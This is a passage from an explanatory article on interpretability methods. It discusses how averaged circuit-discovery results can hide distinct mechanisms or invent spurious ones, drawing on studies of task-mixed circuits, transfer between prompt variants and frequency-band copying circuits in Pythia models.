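| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as either of them on its own because it includes parts of both. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither.

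When Rai and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG, the same broad pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair, though some mixed circuits did noticeably worse than a dedicated one. With the cruder attribution patching, it appeared in seven of nine. In one exception, the mixed circuit captured mostly addition, scoring 0.71 on that task and 0.08 on entity binding. An uneven mixture also worked in GPT-2 small, where indirect object prompts made up 30 percent of the mixture and the resulting circuit still reached 88 percent of the score of a circuit built for them alone.

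Faithfulness tests whether a circuit contains enough to reproduce the model's behavior. A circuit that contains two mechanisms can pass this test even though many of its edges may do nothing on any given prompt.

Mixing addition with boxes is artificial. To see whether the same problem can go unnoticed within a single task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, such as indirect object prompts with three people instead of two, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in one respect. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. The table counts each pair of variants once for each model.

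| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Where transfer failed in one direction, the drop could be large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93. Transfer in only one direction might mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

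The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them come from swapping names for letters, which failed in every model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the reverse transfer scored 0.60 against 0.73. Other failures were marginal. One shortfall was 5.9 percentage points, where the allowance for noise was 5.3. That allowance covers variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from repeating the circuit search on a new sample, which can replace many edges.

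### Grouping prompts before averaging

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues sort the examples into groups and find a circuit for each group. Their method scores every edge on each example and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of that example's total score. It then compresses each set to 20 numbers, clusters the examples by those numbers, and runs the ordinary circuit search once per cluster. The method uses no information about which task or variant an example belongs to.

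This worked well on the mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained examples of a single task. In GPT-2 small, each cluster's circuit scored highly on its own task and near zero on almost every other task, while random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked moderately well on all tasks.

The results were weaker within a task. The automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters split the data too finely, typically giving ten clusters for two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the number in advance. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the clusters separated the variants, with 87 to 100 percent of examples falling in a cluster dominated by one variant. But the circuits of those clusters showed a clear division of labour in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other 129 pairs,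 clustering was not consistently better than splitting the data at random.

The method therefore finds differences that are already fairly obvious but is unproven on subtle ones. Rai and colleagues present the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by running the circuits. That caution is right, because two prompts can give different edge scores for reasons unrelated to how the model solves the task.

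### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues show how misleading such differences can be. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The rule is the same for any choice of words. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew on all four. They found circuits with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely change the output. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

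Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two from the same band. The gap was reliably above zero in every model, which a researcher could take as evidence that the model handles rare words differently from common ones. But the gap was much smaller than the disagreement between repeated searches on the same band.

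Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the extra edges specifically helped their own band. They started with the core of edges that appeared under all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band. The unique edges alone produced no correct answers. Only 1 or 2 percent of them appeared in all three samples.

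In a second test, which bypassed the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the run of another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. They call the overall pattern phantom specialization.

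A negative result like this is informative only if the tests could have detected a difference. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model. The analysis behind the negative result detected a difference in all six. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule.

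Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one family of models and one kind of variation in the prompts, and their control is a toy example with two mechanisms that were easy to tell apart. Their method keeps or removes an edge at all text positions together, so it could miss two bands that use the same edge at different positions. It also can't detect differences between features inside a component. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94 to 99 percent of the benefit carrying over between bands.

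Circuits that are interchangeable on average are also limited as explanations of single answers. In the four larger models, two such circuits disagreed on 7 to 22 percent of examples, with one giving the right answer and the other a wrong one. Frequency isn't the reason for the disagreements, because circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band.

### When different circuits count as different mechanisms

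To count mechanisms, it helps to find a circuit separately for each group of prompts and then run each circuit on the other group. We can't count them by comparing edges, because the copying circuits had different edges but did the same work. We also can't count them from one circuit's faithfulness, because Rai and colleagues built a faithful circuit out of two mechanisms.

There is no good reason to speak of two mechanisms at that level of detail if both transfers succeed, no matter how little the edges overlap. If both fail by a wide margin, and keep failing when the search is repeated on fresh samples, it is reasonable to conclude that there are two. The claim about names and letters is fairly strong by this standard, although it still needs the repeated searches. The prompt families that Franco and colleagues found in indirect object identification haven't met the standard, because nobody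 has run one family's circuit on another's prompts.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues also observed it. In their largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on more common words, while the reverse transfer reached 72 percent. They attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the other circuits. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same number of edges, so size can't directly explain their 86 one-way pairs. But an easy variant may need fewer of those edges, leaving room for edges that help on other variants.

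A transfer score is itself an average over a test set, so a circuit for three-person prompts might do well on two-person prompts on average but fail on the sentence someone is asking about.

### The case for averages

The mean is still the right statistic for predicting what a change to the model will do across many prompts.

Suppose an engineer wants to delete a head to make a model cheaper to run. The altered model will meet thousands of prompts that nobody has seen yet, so a list of the prompts on which the head was an actual cause is of little use. The engineer needs the expected total change, and for *N* prompts from the distribution D that is

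E[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N] = *N* · μ

This holds however unevenly the effects are spread. If deleting the head lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on average, the engineer should expect 200 more errors in 10,000 prompts, whether those errors are scattered evenly or all come from one type of sentence.

The mean is also the best single guess for an untested prompt, as measured by expected squared error. The standard deviation measures how far off that guess tends to be.

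Masking makes an answer harder to explain, but it is not a problem when an engineer wants to predict the effect of removing a head. Removing the main head of the two-head model leaves the answer unchanged, as the head's average effect of zero predicts. Freezing the backup shows that the main head is an actual cause, which would wrongly suggest that removing it changes the answer.

These predictions hold only for the metric, the intervention and the prompts that the researcher measured. Someone who cares about errors has to average errors rather than logit differences, as head C shows. The replacement value matters at least as much. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy when everything outside the circuit carried corrupted values. When those values were set to zero instead, accuracy fell almost to chance in the three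 largest. An engineer who plans to delete components should therefore measure the effect of deleting them, all at once, because heads interact and their separate average effects may not sum to the combined effect.

### What to report beside the mean

The mean effect is not enough for a reader who wants to know about a single run or a different mix of prompts. For a single component, the researcher already has most of the missing information.

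- The effect on every prompt, in a file that also identifies the clean and corrupted prompt in each pair.
- The standard deviation and the smallest and largest effects, from which a reader can work out how many prompts the mean guarantees.
- The number of right answers that the patch turned wrong and the number of wrong answers that it turned right, as two separate figures.
- The mean for each template or variant, where the dataset has them.
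- The direction of patching and the source of the replacement values.

For head B, a summary might read: "Replacing the head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 0.5 on average over ten prompts (standard deviation 1.0, range 0 to 2.5). The replacement made two correct answers wrong." This is only slightly longer than the mean alone, and it clearly distinguishes B from head A. If the paper also explains a particular answer, it should add the effect on that prompt and list any components the researcher froze.

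Circuits need further checks. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three independent searches, or five for models of a billion parameters or more, and suggest keeping only the edges that most of the searches select. They also recommend testing exactly the selected edges. Many studies preserve every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, a more lenient test that raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. A paper that claims two kinds of prompt use different circuits should report the transfer scores in both directions.

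Averaging over models can mislead in the same way as averaging over prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, the share of edges common to all conditions correlated at 0.96 with relative circuit size. Within a single model, the correlation averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the models, so the researchers advise publishing each model's results alongside any pooled ones.
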